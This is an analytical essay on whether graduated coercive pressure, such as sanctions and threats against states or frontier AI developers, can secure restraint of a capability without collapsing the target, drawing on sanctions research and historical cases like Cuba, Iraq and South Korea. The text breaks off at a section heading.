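# Whether graduated pressure can make an actor restrain its capabilities without forcing its collapse

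## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Coercion is the use of threats to get another actor to change what it does. Governments use it on one another in disputes over borders, hostages and weapons programmes. Regulators use it on companies, starting with a warning letter and going as far as revoking a licence. Coercion often fails. The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts.

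Coercion gets harder when the coercer wants the target to give up or limit a capability but also to survive. A government may want a neighbour to have no nuclear weapons but not want it to fall into civil war. It may want a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to hold back a dangerous system without going bankrupt.

Whether coercion succeeds depends largely on what the coercer demands. In October 1962 President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Todd Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, treats both as ultimatums, in which the target could yield or fight. But the Soviet government could remove the missiles, absorb the embarrassment and remain in power, and it did. Complying would have ended Hussein's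 government, so the demand left him much less reason to yield. He stayed, and the invasion followed. Two cases prove little, especially since the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal and Iraq did not, but they show that demands can range from giving up a capability to giving up power.

### Threats, demands and promises

Compellence means using threats or limited harm to make an actor do something or stop doing something, while deterrence means using threats to keep it from starting. Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and distinguished it from deterrence by timing and by who has to move first. A government that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait. To compel, it has to start some harm, or commit itself to doing so, and then stop when the other side gives way. For example, keeping North Korea from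 attacking the South is deterrence, and getting it to give up nuclear weapons it already has is compellence. Pauly, in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, warns that compellence can undermine deterrence.

Yielding to compellence is also more visible than yielding to deterrence. As Schelling observes, the Soviet Union could always say it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but it could hardly claim it had been about to remove the missiles from Cuba anyway.

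Compellence that aims to get a target to stop or undo an action without full-scale war is usually called coercive diplomacy. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), George and Simons rank its possible aims from least to most ambitious: getting the opponent to stop short of its goal, to undo what it has already done, or to change its own government. They place a change of government at the outer limit of the strategy, where a defensive threat starts to look offensive. Kennedy demanded that his opponent undo an action, while Bush demanded a change of government.

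All coercion needs the target's cooperation, however grudging. Tami Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) notes that military officers dislike this idea because they expect to hold the initiative. Denial works without that cooperation by taking away the means of building a capability, and it makes no demand that the target could meet to end the measure. Sanctions on al-Qaeda are an example. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* argues that sanctions on such a group should aim to constrain what it can do, because its members will endure great hardship before they change course. It reports that targeted UN sanctions were effective 27 percent of the time when they aimed to constrain or send a signal, against 10 percent when they aimed to coerce a change in behaviour. Constraining is an easier goal, so the gap does not make denial the better tool for every purpose. A single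 measure can both deny and compel. An asset freeze may deprive a group of money and also push it towards negotiation, but it works as compellence only so far as the group could do something to get the assets back.

Graduated pressure is pressure that a coercer applies in steps, each heavier than the last, with a chance to comply at every step. George and Simons describe an attempt in Bosnia in February 1993, when the Clinton administration demanded that the combatants let humanitarian aid through and accept a territorial settlement. It backed the demand with allusions to airpower and calls for tougher sanctions, and in April it persuaded the UN Security Council to authorise enforcement of a no-fly zone. European allies then objected to harsher military steps, and by early summer the escalation had stalled. Schelling gives the example of a landlord who shuts off the water and electricity instead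 of throwing the tenants out. Little happens on the first day, no single moment calls for a violent response, and the tenants decide when to leave.

Pressure of this kind needs a satisfiable demand, one that the target can meet, can show it has met, and can survive meeting. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and France intended to annex it. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. This persuaded France to withdraw. France was able to meet the demand, everyone could see whether it had, and the French state did not depend on the valley.

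A demand can fail this test without threatening the target's life, for example by being too vague. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets more readily comply with narrow goals, such as holding an election or handing over suspects, than with general ones like improving human rights. A government would also struggle to prove that it had "improved human rights." In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same 1966 book, Schelling writes that the victim has to know what the coercer wants and may need to hear what the coercer does not want. He adds that a deadline can be too short for the target to comply, or so long that compliance becomes unnecessary.

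Assurance is the coercer's promise, stated or implied, that a target which complies will not be punished anyway. A library makes such a promise when it announces an amnesty on fines to get its books back. Relief is the lifting of the pressure once the target has complied. Neither is a reward, since the target gains nothing beyond the end of the threat. Assurance is hard to give, partly because the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise less so, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

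Restraint means not building, not using or not releasing a capability that the actor could have. Reporting on a capability is not restraint. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme together with closer verification. The limits were restraint, and the verification let others check them, but inspectors can also monitor a programme that is growing. Likewise, a developer exercises restraint if it trains a model and keeps it off the market, but not if it releases the model with a thorough safety report.

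Collapse means the target stops functioning as an actor. This happens when a government falls, as Muammar Qaddafi's did in Libya in 2011, or when a company shuts down, fails or leaves the market.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Scholars often sort attempts at coercion into successes and failures. Pauly does this to keep his theory simple, counting partial concessions as success and grouping targets that ignore a threat with targets that lash out. That sorting is too coarse for the question of restraint without collapse, which requires separate names for at least four outcomes.

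Compliance is what Truman got from de Gaulle: the target did what the coercer asked, and the pressure could stop.

The United States got defiance with endurance from Iraq for much of the 1990s. Iraq had destroyed its weapons programmes and admitted inspectors but never made a full confession, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose sanctions without them. Targets can hold out for a long time because their economies adjust. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe labour and capital moving into other sectors until growth resumes from a lower base and people conclude that the worst is over. Roughly 40 percent of the successes in their data came in the first year of sanctions, while at least 60 percent of the failures ran for more than three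 years. Some of that pattern surely arises because stubborn targets face longer sanctions, so duration itself may explain less than it appears to.

Concealment is harder to spot. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons and continued the rest covertly, through activities it could more easily deny. South Africa's leaders dismantled a secret nuclear arsenal, mainly, in Pauly's account, because they did not want a Black-majority government to inherit it. Between 1989 and 1993, they also carried out a plan to hide from international inspectors that they had ever built weapons. An outsider who judged only by declarations would overestimate Iran's restraint and overlook South Africa's.

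Collapse can follow any of these. Hussein's government fell after it defied pressure. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later American and British airpower helped to topple him. A collapsed target stops building the capability, at least for a time, so a coercer that counts only weapons or models will count collapse as a success, but collapse is a failure for a coercer that wanted a working government or company at the end.

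### A rule for the target's choice

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro describe a rational target as deciding whether to comply by weighing two likelihoods: that the coercer will carry out the threat if the target resists, and that the coercer will make no further demands if the target complies. Pauly draws the same choice as a tree in which the coercer decides whether to punish the target after either a refusal or a concession.

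Let *c* be the cost of complying and *S* the size of the punishment. Let *p* be the chance of punishment after a refusal and *q* the chance of punishment despite compliance. A target that refuses expects to lose *pS*. A target that complies expects to lose *c* + *qS*. It therefore complies when

*c* + *qS* < *pS*, which is the same as *c* < (*p* − *q*)*S*.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real crisis. Suppose the target would lose 100 if punished and 30 by complying. It puts the chance of punishment at 0.7 if it refuses and 0.1 if it complies. Its expected loss is then 70 if it refuses and 30 + 10 = 40 if it complies. In the shorter form, (0.7 − 0.1) × 100 = 60, which exceeds 30, so the target complies. Any loss from compliance below 60 would be a tolerable cost, one the target can bear and prefers to the punishment for refusing.

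The key quantity in the formula is the gap between *p* and *q*. If the two are equal, the right-hand side is zero however large *S* is, so no punishment will persuade a target to comply if it loses anything by doing so.

Like Sechser's basic model, the rule allows a target only to accept or refuse a demand, though real targets bargain. It also assumes a single, risk-neutral decision-maker. Leaders who fear for their lives if they comply are not risk-neutral, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk expect them to gamble that the sanctions will never hurt them.

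The rule also needs a survival limit, *B*, which is the largest loss the target can bear and still function. Suppose *B* is 80. The threatened punishment of 100 would now make the target collapse, but the threat can still produce compliance because the target loses only 30 by complying. A threat can exceed *B* as long as the loss from complying stays below *B*. The target must also trust the coercer's promise not to punish it after it complies, because that punishment would raise its total loss to 130 and make it collapse. On the numbers above, the chance of collapse is 10 percent if the target complies and 70 percent if it refuses.

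If complying instead meant a loss of 90, it would certainly destroy the target, whereas refusing would leave a 30 percent chance of survival. A heavier threat would not help, because losses of 100 and 1,000 are the same to an actor that cannot survive a loss of 80. A government facing a demand for its own removal is in this position, which is why Pauly treats such demands as excessive.

A threat above the survival limit is safe only if the coercer never carries it out. Some targets will misjudge the odds, miss the deadline or gamble. The coercer must then either back down, which makes its next threat less believable, or impose a punishment of 100 on a target that can bear only 80. The punishment would make the target collapse, even though it could have survived meeting the demand.

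Smaller steps avoid that choice for a while, but the damage may add up. If each step does lasting damage of 20, two steps bring the total to 40, and complying, which adds 30, brings it to 70, still below 80. After a third step the total is 60, and complying would raise it to 90, so the target can no longer survive a demand that it could have survived at the start. Schelling warned more generally that a compellent action may exhaust the opponent until he has nothing left to lose.

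### States and companies

States and companies should be studied together because both must weigh what they would lose by giving in against the chance of being punished whether or not they give in. Sechser compares coercion to bargaining before a civil trial, where the plaintiff uses the prospect of an expensive trial as a state uses the prospect of war. Most of the historical cases also involve states. Pauly counts at least twenty-one times that states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while governments have only begun to write laws for frontier AI developers.

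The comparison has limits. A company's owners can replace its managers or sell their shares and invest elsewhere, so its collapse need not ruin them as the fall of a government can ruin a dictator. A company can also escape a demand by moving its staff and computers abroad, where the capability survives beyond the government's reach. Finally, a company answers to courts, which can lower *p*, the chance of punishment after refusal, by striking down a penalty. They can also lower *q*, the chance of punishment despite compliance, by holding a regulator to a settlement, which no court could do for Qaddafi in 2011.

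## The case for limited demands backed by rising pressure

An optimist about coercion would argue that a target will give way if the coercer demands something limited and steadily increases the penalty for refusing. Much of the theory behind this view comes from the political scientist Alexander George, who developed it with colleagues by studying seven American attempts at coercive diplomacy between 1941 and 1991. George was more cautious than many who use his work, and expected that only a few crises would allow high confidence in the strategy. Supporters of limited demands can also point to statistics on economic sanctions and to research on why so few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons.

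### How the size of a demand changes the odds

George begins with the coercer's choice of demand, which affects both sides. A larger demand gives the target more reason to resist. It can also weaken the threat, because the target may doubt that the coercer would make large sacrifices for something beyond its own important interests. The coercer is in the best position when the target believes that the coercer cares more about having the demand met than the target does about refusing it, which George calls an asymmetry of motivation.

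In the rule *c* < (*p* − *q*)*S*, a larger demand therefore raises *c*, the target's loss from complying, and may lower *p*, the chance of punishment after a refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the punishment *S* is 100, the loss *c* is 50, and the target sees a 0.1 chance *q* of punishment even if it complies. If it puts *p* at 0.7, the right-hand side is 60 and it complies. If it doubts that the coercer would fight over such a demand and puts *p* at 0.5, the right-hand side is 40 and it refuses.

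The United States put pressure on North Vietnam twice within about four years, which makes a rough test possible. In 1961, communist forces backed by North Vietnam were close to overrunning Laos. President Kennedy gave up on keeping an anti-communist government there and asked for a ceasefire and neutrality. The communists answered his first conciliatory signals with a new offensive. Kennedy then added threats, ordering American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms and later sending troops to Thailand. He also promised to withdraw the American military mission if the communist governments did the same, and the two sides reached a compromise.

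In 1965 President Johnson used limited bombing to press North Vietnam to give up its campaign in South Vietnam, but it refused. George and Simons explain the different outcomes in Laos and Vietnam by what North Vietnam stood to lose. Its leaders could accept a neutral Laos and still pursue their main goal of unifying Vietnam, but in 1965 the United States asked them to abandon that goal. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had pushed for a settlement in Laos, while China encouraged North Vietnam to hold out in 1965, and because Johnson never made his demands very clear.

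The size of a demand depends on what the target would lose by meeting it, and George's three types of demand (to stop an action, to undo it, or to change the government) are only a loose guide to that loss. Among the seven cases, demands to stop produced one success, one failure and one unclear result. Demands to undo produced one success and two failures, and the only demand for a change of government, made of Nicaragua, had an unclear result. Johnson asked North Vietnam only to stop, but stopping meant giving up the national cause of unification. Kennedy asked the Soviet Union to undo its deployment of missiles in Cuba, but the missiles mattered less to the Soviet government than unification did to North Vietnam's.

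### Why weak states refuse

Weak states often refuse to give in to a great power even though they can expect to lose a war against it. One explanation is that the great power has demanded something they cannot give up and survive. Conceding may endanger the state, its regime or the leader who has to decide, and a demand that is harmless to the state may still be fatal to the leader.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration backed the contra rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government and sought to change that government. George and Simons observe that in such a case the terms of a settlement can threaten the target more than the punishment does. They think the administration might have achieved most of its regional security aims in 1984 if it had offered suitable assurances and settled for less than a Sandinista collapse.

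Iraq in 1990 is a harder case. The United States and its partners demanded that Saddam Hussein withdraw from Kuwait, which would have left Iraq's own territory and government intact. He refused, probably in part because he thought accepting an ultimatum would humiliate him and damage him too much politically. George and Simons admit that they lack good evidence of his thinking. If they are right, a coercer has to consider whether the leader could survive complying with a demand that clearly doesn't threaten the country's survival.

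Heavy punishment failed against Japan in 1941. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and abandon its hopes of dominating the region, and in July it cut off Japan's oil. Japan's leaders knew the United States was stronger, but with their fuel running out, they saw war as the only alternative to giving up their ambitions, and they attacked Pearl Harbor.

A coercer can sometimes make complying safer for the target's leader while giving up little, by offering a face-saving concession or a larger inducement. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked only for the removal of the missiles, which left Fidel Castro in power and Soviet influence in Cuba intact. He also offered substantial concessions towards the end.

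Almost any refusal can look like a fight for survival in hindsight, which weakens the survival explanation. George makes a similar complaint about analysts who say a threat failed because it was too weak, when their only evidence is that it failed. A proper test of the explanation would require judging how dangerous a demand is before the target responds.

### How the pressure should rise

George distinguishes four ways of applying pressure. An ultimatum combines a specific demand, a deadline and a threat of punishment. A tacit ultimatum creates the same urgency without stating all three, as the oil embargo on Japan did. In the "gradual turning of the screw", the coercer warns at the start that it will increase the pressure step by step, but sets no deadline. In the "try-and-see" approach, the coercer makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits for the response before deciding on another.

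Gradual pressure has practical advantages over an ultimatum, which can provoke the target into attacking first and forces the coercer either to carry out its threat or to back down. Ultimatums also work poorly when the target complies only in part. Before the Gulf War, officials in the first Bush administration feared that Hussein would withdraw from only part of Kuwait, which would have eased the pressure on him while he kept some of his gains. A coercer that moves in steps can pause after a partial concession and then ask for the rest. It also has time to win allies' support.

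The seven cases nevertheless give little support to the gradual approach. The United States used some form of ultimatum in Laos, Cuba, Japan and Iraq. It got what it wanted in Laos and Cuba, but the Japan and Iraq cases ended in war. None of the three cases without an ultimatum, Vietnam, Libya and Nicaragua, was a clear success. George and Simons doubt that success requires an ultimatum, but they conclude that milder approaches are unlikely to work when the demand matters greatly to the target.

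Part of this pattern may come from how leaders choose among the approaches. Johnson may have avoided an ultimatum in 1965 because he did not want to order all-out air attacks if North Vietnam rejected it. A leader who chooses gradual pressure for that reason already has a weak threat, and the target may know it.

George and Simons list eight conditions that favour success. Four concern the coercer: a clear objective, strong motivation, strong leadership, and support at home and abroad. They give more weight to the remaining four:

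- The target believes that the coercer cares more about the outcome than it does.
- The target feels that it has to respond quickly.
- The target fears an escalation it could not accept.
- Both sides know the precise terms that would end the crisis.

All four factors were present in Laos and Cuba, and no other case clearly had more than one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because George and Simons drew the list from the same cases it is supposed to explain. The list also raises a problem for gradual pressure because it includes urgency, which gradual pressure does not create by George's own definition.

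### What the sanctions record shows

The best-known statistics on sanctions come from a project at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 and found that sanctions succeeded in about a third of them. Gary Hufbauer later extended the count to 224 episodes by adding newer cases and splitting long ones whose goals had changed, and the success rate stayed at about a third.

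Hufbauer's updated account, *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, calls its standards of success tolerant. An episode counts as a success if the government imposing the sanctions achieved at least part of its goal and the sanctions contributed substantially. Damaging the target's economy or satisfying voters who want action does not count. The political scientist Robert Pape reassessed the cases by a stricter standard and found far fewer successes.

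The results for 1970 to 2014 differ by goal:

| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| Regime change and democratization | 22 | 51 | 30% |
| Disrupting military adventures | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Impairing military strength | 7 | 16 | 30% |
| Other major policy change | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All goals | 53 | 108 | 33% |

Hufbauer groups the two military goals with other major policy changes as "high policy" goals. Of the 53 episodes with such goals, 15 succeeded, or 28 percent. The text of his essay gives 22 percent, which is 15 out of 68, so the calculation may have counted the successes twice in the total.

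Modest goals succeeded more often, at 46 percent against 28 percent, as George's theory would predict. But with so few cases, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if goals made no difference. Modest goals also did better in the earlier period, between 1914 and 1969, succeeding in 7 of 11 episodes, compared with 9 of 35 for high policy goals.

The figures for regime change fit less well. If governments resist hardest when their survival is at stake, regime change should have one of the lowest success rates, but it succeeds about as often as the high policy goals. One reason may be that the category includes democratization, and some governments can hold an election and survive it. Another is that when regime change is the goal, Hufbauer counts an episode as a success if sanctions help bring down the government, even if that government refused every demand. Some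 of those 22 successes may therefore be failures for a coercer that wants restraint without collapse.

### Threats that work before sanctions begin

Records of sanctions can also make pressure look weaker than it is. A government that expects a penalty it cannot withstand may give in as soon as it hears the threat, or may never do what would provoke the penalty. Sanctions then fall mainly on governments that have already decided to bear them, which political scientists call a selection effect.

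A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 20 countries would start nuclear weapons programmes if nobody punished them. The threat of sanctions deters 12. The other eight start programmes, and sanctions stop one of them. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find one success in eight, or about 13 percent, although the policy had prevented or ended 13 of the 20 programmes, or 65 percent.

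The Peterson Institute's records capture some of this because they include threats that governments never had to carry out. According to Hufbauer, the mere threat of sanctions persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s and reversed a coup in Paraguay in 1996. But such records cannot include a country that never started a weapons programme because it expected sanctions.

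Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has tried to measure that hidden effect. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, he began by asking why nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. Miller argues that laws passed by the US Congress in the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions believable, so countries that relied on the United States for trade, aid or military protection had too much to lose.

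Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tests this explanation using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new set of cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. As the explanation predicts, he finds that countries that depended on the United States were less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the laws came in, and that most sanctions imposed since then failed. Miller attributes these failures to the sanctions falling on regimes with little to lose.

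Miller developed the argument in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which four scholars review in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). One of them, Matthew Fuhrmann, reports that sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in only 3 of Miller's 22 cases. He says judging the policy by that figure is like judging speed limits by the number of tickets police write, without counting the drivers who slow down.

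Sanctions can still work after a programme has begun if the government misjudged the risk, either because it thought the United States would not impose sanctions or because it expected milder ones. Miller puts South Korea and Taiwan in the first group. Both faced grave military threats, depended heavily on the United States, and started their programmes before Congress passed the new laws. They gave way when the United States made clear that its support was at stake.

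The question of South Korean work on nuclear weapons took time to settle. Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* describes a meeting in Seoul in mid-1977 at which the American ambassador was still discussing with officials and scientists how to prevent it. Taiwan continued its own work for a time despite earlier American threats. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, suggests that Taiwan's leaders may have believed the threats but feared that the United States would abandon them even if they complied. They may also have thought they could hide the work.

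Another objection to Miller's statistics is that other things changed at about the same time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate limits on what they would sell. Miller takes account of whether each country had joined the treaty, but Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of countries outside it, and that the years after 1970 overlap too much with those after 1976 to separate the two effects easily. Macdonald makes a similar point about the exporters, though she notes that, according to some accounts, their controls had little effect until the 1990s. Both reviewers still find Miller's main argument persuasive.

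Others are less convinced that American pressure works. Cleary reviews American efforts in the 1970s involving Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and a West German deal with Brazil in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, and concludes that optimism about them is misplaced. Petrovics (2021) argues in *The Right Tool* that researchers should also count the dangerous reactions that pressure can provoke. Miller's hidden successes would look less valuable if the same policy made the remaining programmes more dangerous.

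### When the target prizes the capability

Limited demands may succeed simply because they require little. Hufbauer's examples of modest goals include freeing a political prisoner and protecting people who want to emigrate. A government can usually do either without becoming weaker, so the 46 percent success rate for modest goals is a poor guide to how often pressure will make a government give up a weapon. The 30 percent rate for impairing military strength is a better guide, and Miller's 14 percent rate for nuclear programmes already under way is better than either.

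Making an actor restrain a capability it prizes also seems to require heavier pressure. Hufbauer finds that when sanctions achieved a high policy goal, they cost the target nearly ten times as much as when they failed, and he advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength instead of gradually. But a coercer that wants the target to survive cannot keep raising the cost.

South Korea and Taiwan are the best counterexamples to this objection. Nuclear weapons would have been valuable to both, given the threats they faced, but both gave up their programmes. They could survive without the bomb as long as the United States kept protecting them, and losing that protection might have been worse than going without the bomb. So a demand can be limited even when the target badly wants what it is giving up.

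That reply works best for targets that depend on the coercer. In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time when prior relations had been cordial and 18 percent when they had been hostile. The coercer also has to keep caring about the demand. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) treats Pakistan, like Taiwan, as a case in which a believable threat halted a nuclear programme already under way. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and pushed the issue aside. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

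A coercer can avoid adding conditions to its demand. Miller (2019) advises governments to prioritise nuclear restraint over their other disputes with a country, rather than withhold relief until the country changes its behaviour in many areas. Each extra condition gives the target more to lose by complying.

Coercers also do better when they act early. George and Simons note that a target can more easily halt an effort it has just begun, especially one that relies on outside help, than reverse one it has finished. In Laos, Kennedy was trying to stop an offensive that was still under way and depended on foreign support. By the time the United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, Iraq had already occupied the country, and leaving meant a public retreat. A government that has not started a weapons programme can give way without anyone knowing it had considered one.

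## The case that gradual pressure hardens its target or breaks it

The claim that sanctions succeed about a third of the time depends on what researchers count as a success and how much of it they credit to sanctions. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) puts the rate at about one in twenty. Other critics accept that pressure can work but object to applying it slowly, because time lets a target find new suppliers, rally its public and wait for the coercer's allies to lose interest. If they are right, a government that raises pressure in steps to avoid breaking its target may only help it prepare.

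### Pape's recount

Pape re-examined the 1990 edition of the Hufbauer study, which covered 115 cases and reported 40 successes. The study scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the coercer got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A partly successful result with a modest contribution from sanctions (3 × 3) therefore qualified.

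Pape starts from a narrower definition. Economic sanctions, for him, try to change a government's political behaviour by making its country poorer. He excludes trade disputes, where both sides are after money, and economic warfare, which aims to weaken an enemy's army. To count as a success, a case then has to pass three tests:

- The target conceded a significant part of what the coercer demanded.
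- The coercer threatened or imposed the sanctions before the target changed its behaviour.
- No other explanation for the change is more credible.

The third test matters most, and he applies it mainly by looking at timing. If a target held out against sanctions for years and gave in soon after a military threat, he credits the threat, unless the target's leaders said otherwise at the time. If the sanctions and the threat came within days of each other and the leaders made no such statements, he calls the case indeterminate.

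| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigerian troops overran the breakaway state of Biafra |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Egypt refused international control of the Suez Canal |
| The dispute was commercial | 6 | Britain and the United States sought compensation from Mexico for seized property |
| Indeterminate | 3 | South Africa raided Lesotho while strangling its economy |
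| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel |

Five successes in 115 cases is 4 percent. Pape also removes 30 cases from the full list that he considers duplicates or not sanctions, which raises the rate to 6 percent, or 9 percent if the three indeterminate cases count as successes.

Some of his corrections are hard to dispute. The 1990 edition credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration, and Greece gave way to that threat. Rhodesia is more a matter of judgement. Its white minority government came under sanctions in 1965 but suffered little from them for about ten years. It sought terms only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid.

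Three of the five remaining successes concerned small matters, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners. South Korea is the only one in which a government gave up a step towards nuclear weapons, and Pape credits sanctions there mainly because he lacks firm evidence for another cause. He does not count Taiwan as a success because it kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising in 1976 to stop. Taiwan did eventually abandon its programme, so whether it counts depends on the date at which the outcome is judged.

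### Whether the standard is too strict

Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that their study examined whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, but Pape had judged it as if it examined whether sanctions caused the outcome. In *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, Pape (1998) stood by his findings.

Each standard is reasonable for a different question. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, so he was right to set aside the 18 cases decided by force. But graduated pressure can begin with sanctions and end with a military threat. In seven of those 18 cases, the target gave in to a threat before it was defeated, which counts as a success for compellence even though sanctions had failed.

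The other 11 cases of force look worse for a coercer that wants its target to survive. In six, the target conceded nothing before it lost a war, and in five, foreign-backed plotters overthrew or killed the target's leader. The target government therefore fell in at least ten of the 40 claimed successes.

Broader definitions of success give much higher rates than either study. The course text *Sanctions Effectiveness* gives a range of 40.8 to 56.3 percent when researchers count negotiated settlements as successes. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, doubts that scholars should even be asking whether sanctions "work". A government has to choose among its options, and one that succeeds one time in twenty may still be the best if the alternative is war. That is a good reason to use sanctions even when they will probably fail.

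### How time helps the target

Time can work against the coercer on each side of the target's rule for complying, *c* < (*p* − *q*)*S*.

First, the punishment *S* shrinks as the target adapts. Pape gives the example of Britain, which depended increasingly on imported food between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War. Enemies blockaded it repeatedly, but its ability to make up for shortages grew faster than its need for imports.

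Foreign traders also help the target withstand sanctions. Bryan Early, a political scientist who responded to Hufbauer's essay, studied nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. He looked for "sanctions busters", countries that sharply increased their trade with the target after the sanctions began. A single sanctions buster made the sanctions 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year. America's closest military allies were especially likely to be sanctions busters. Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France all traded with Cuba, for instance.

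Second, the loss from complying, *c*, rises when nationalism makes concession look like surrender to foreigners. Pape thinks this happens even in weak and divided states. Unpopular rulers can also protect themselves by passing the cost to people without power. Under sanctions, black Rhodesians' incomes fell while white Rhodesians' standard of living rose.

Third, the target may doubt that the pressure will last, which lowers *p*. Hufbauer argues that coalitions become harder to hold together as sanctions drag on and more countries must take part. Daniel Drezner, another respondent, agrees that loose coalitions fall apart but finds that those backed by an international organisation do much better, because the target expects them to hold. Early and Robert Spice add that the organisation's size matters. In 164 sanctions episodes, the European Union and the Arab League were very effective at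 stopping their own members from busting sanctions. Early describes UN sanctions on Libya and Iraq, by contrast, as routinely violated.

In the first example, which used invented numbers, the target would lose 30 by complying and 100 if punished. It gave in because (0.7 − 0.1) × 100 = 60, which is more than 30. Suppose that after three years new trading partners have reduced the punishment to 60, and splits among the coercers have reduced its likelihood to 0.5. The result is now (0.5 − 0.1) × 60 = 24, which is less than 30, so the target refuses a demand it would have accepted at the start.

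### Full strength at once or step by step

Hufbauer advises imposing sanctions at full strength rather than gradually, under the heading "Slam the hammer, don't turn the screw." He thinks this makes military escalation less likely, and he gave the same advice on Iraq in 1990, Iran in 2007 and Russia in 2014. His data seem to support him, since successful episodes lasted an average of 4.4 years and failed ones 8.5.

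But like the similar pattern in Biersteker and van Bergeijk's data, those averages do not show that slowness causes failure. A failed episode usually ends when the coercer gives up, so the 8.5 years partly measure the coercer's patience. Suppose a coercer puts the same pressure on ten targets. Three care little about the demand and yield after 2, 4 and 7 years. The other seven would never yield, and the coercer abandons each attempt after 8 or 9 years. Failures would last about twice as long as successes, even though the method was the same.

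Duration also differs from gradualism. A coercer can impose a total embargo on the first day and keep it for decades, or raise pressure through five steps in a month. To test Hufbauer's advice, researchers would have to compare similar targets facing similar demands, some put under full pressure at once and others in steps. Even then, governments tend to choose small steps when they care less about the outcome or their allies are reluctant, and either condition could cause failure by itself.

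Other findings on timing conflict. Pape calculates that sanctions took 14 months on average in the eight cases he counts as successful or indeterminate, and infers that they work fairly quickly or not at all. Early finds that a target without help from sanctions busters is most likely to give in between the fourth and tenth years of sanctions. Eight cases are too few to settle how long sanctions take to work, and Early's result holds only if the coercer can keep other countries from trading with the target for that long.

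The better argument for imposing sanctions at full strength is Hufbauer's finding that, for the most ambitious goals, successful sanctions cost their targets far more than failed ones. Pape, however, finds no statistically significant link between economic loss and success. In his recount, only eight targets lost 4.6 percent or more of their national income. The two that lost the least were Nepal, whose concession to India was the one clear success, and Lesotho, whose concession to South Africa was an indeterminate case. The other six all held out, though they lost more.

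The two results differ partly because force and heavy sanctions often go together. The costliest successes claimed in the 1990 edition included Iran in the 1950s, Rhodesia, Suriname and Germany in the First World War, and Pape attributes all four to force. Heavy sanctions may look effective because governments impose them on enemies they are also prepared to fight. In *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Drury (1998) reanalysed the Hufbauer study's data with a different statistical method and found that most of the relationships behind its policy advice were not significant.

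Drezner has another objection to imposing every sanction at once. He found in his own research that sanctions are far more likely to work as a threat than after a government imposes them. A target that gives in early avoids the harm from sanctions, and it can do so quietly, with less political damage. A coercer that uses everything on the first day gives up the chance of an early concession and has nothing worse left to threaten.

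Hufbauer's advice conflicts with Drezner's less than it seems to, because Hufbauer's concerns sanctions that a coercer has decided to impose and Drezner's concerns the period before that. A coercer could follow both by announcing a severe penalty, leaving time to comply and then imposing all of it. But the coercer would need its allies' agreement in advance, and American and European leaders have often moved slowly because they did not yet have that agreement. The plan also has the same danger as any threat above the survival limit, which is that if the target misjudges the threat, the coercer must back down or break the target.

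### How often pressure brings down a government

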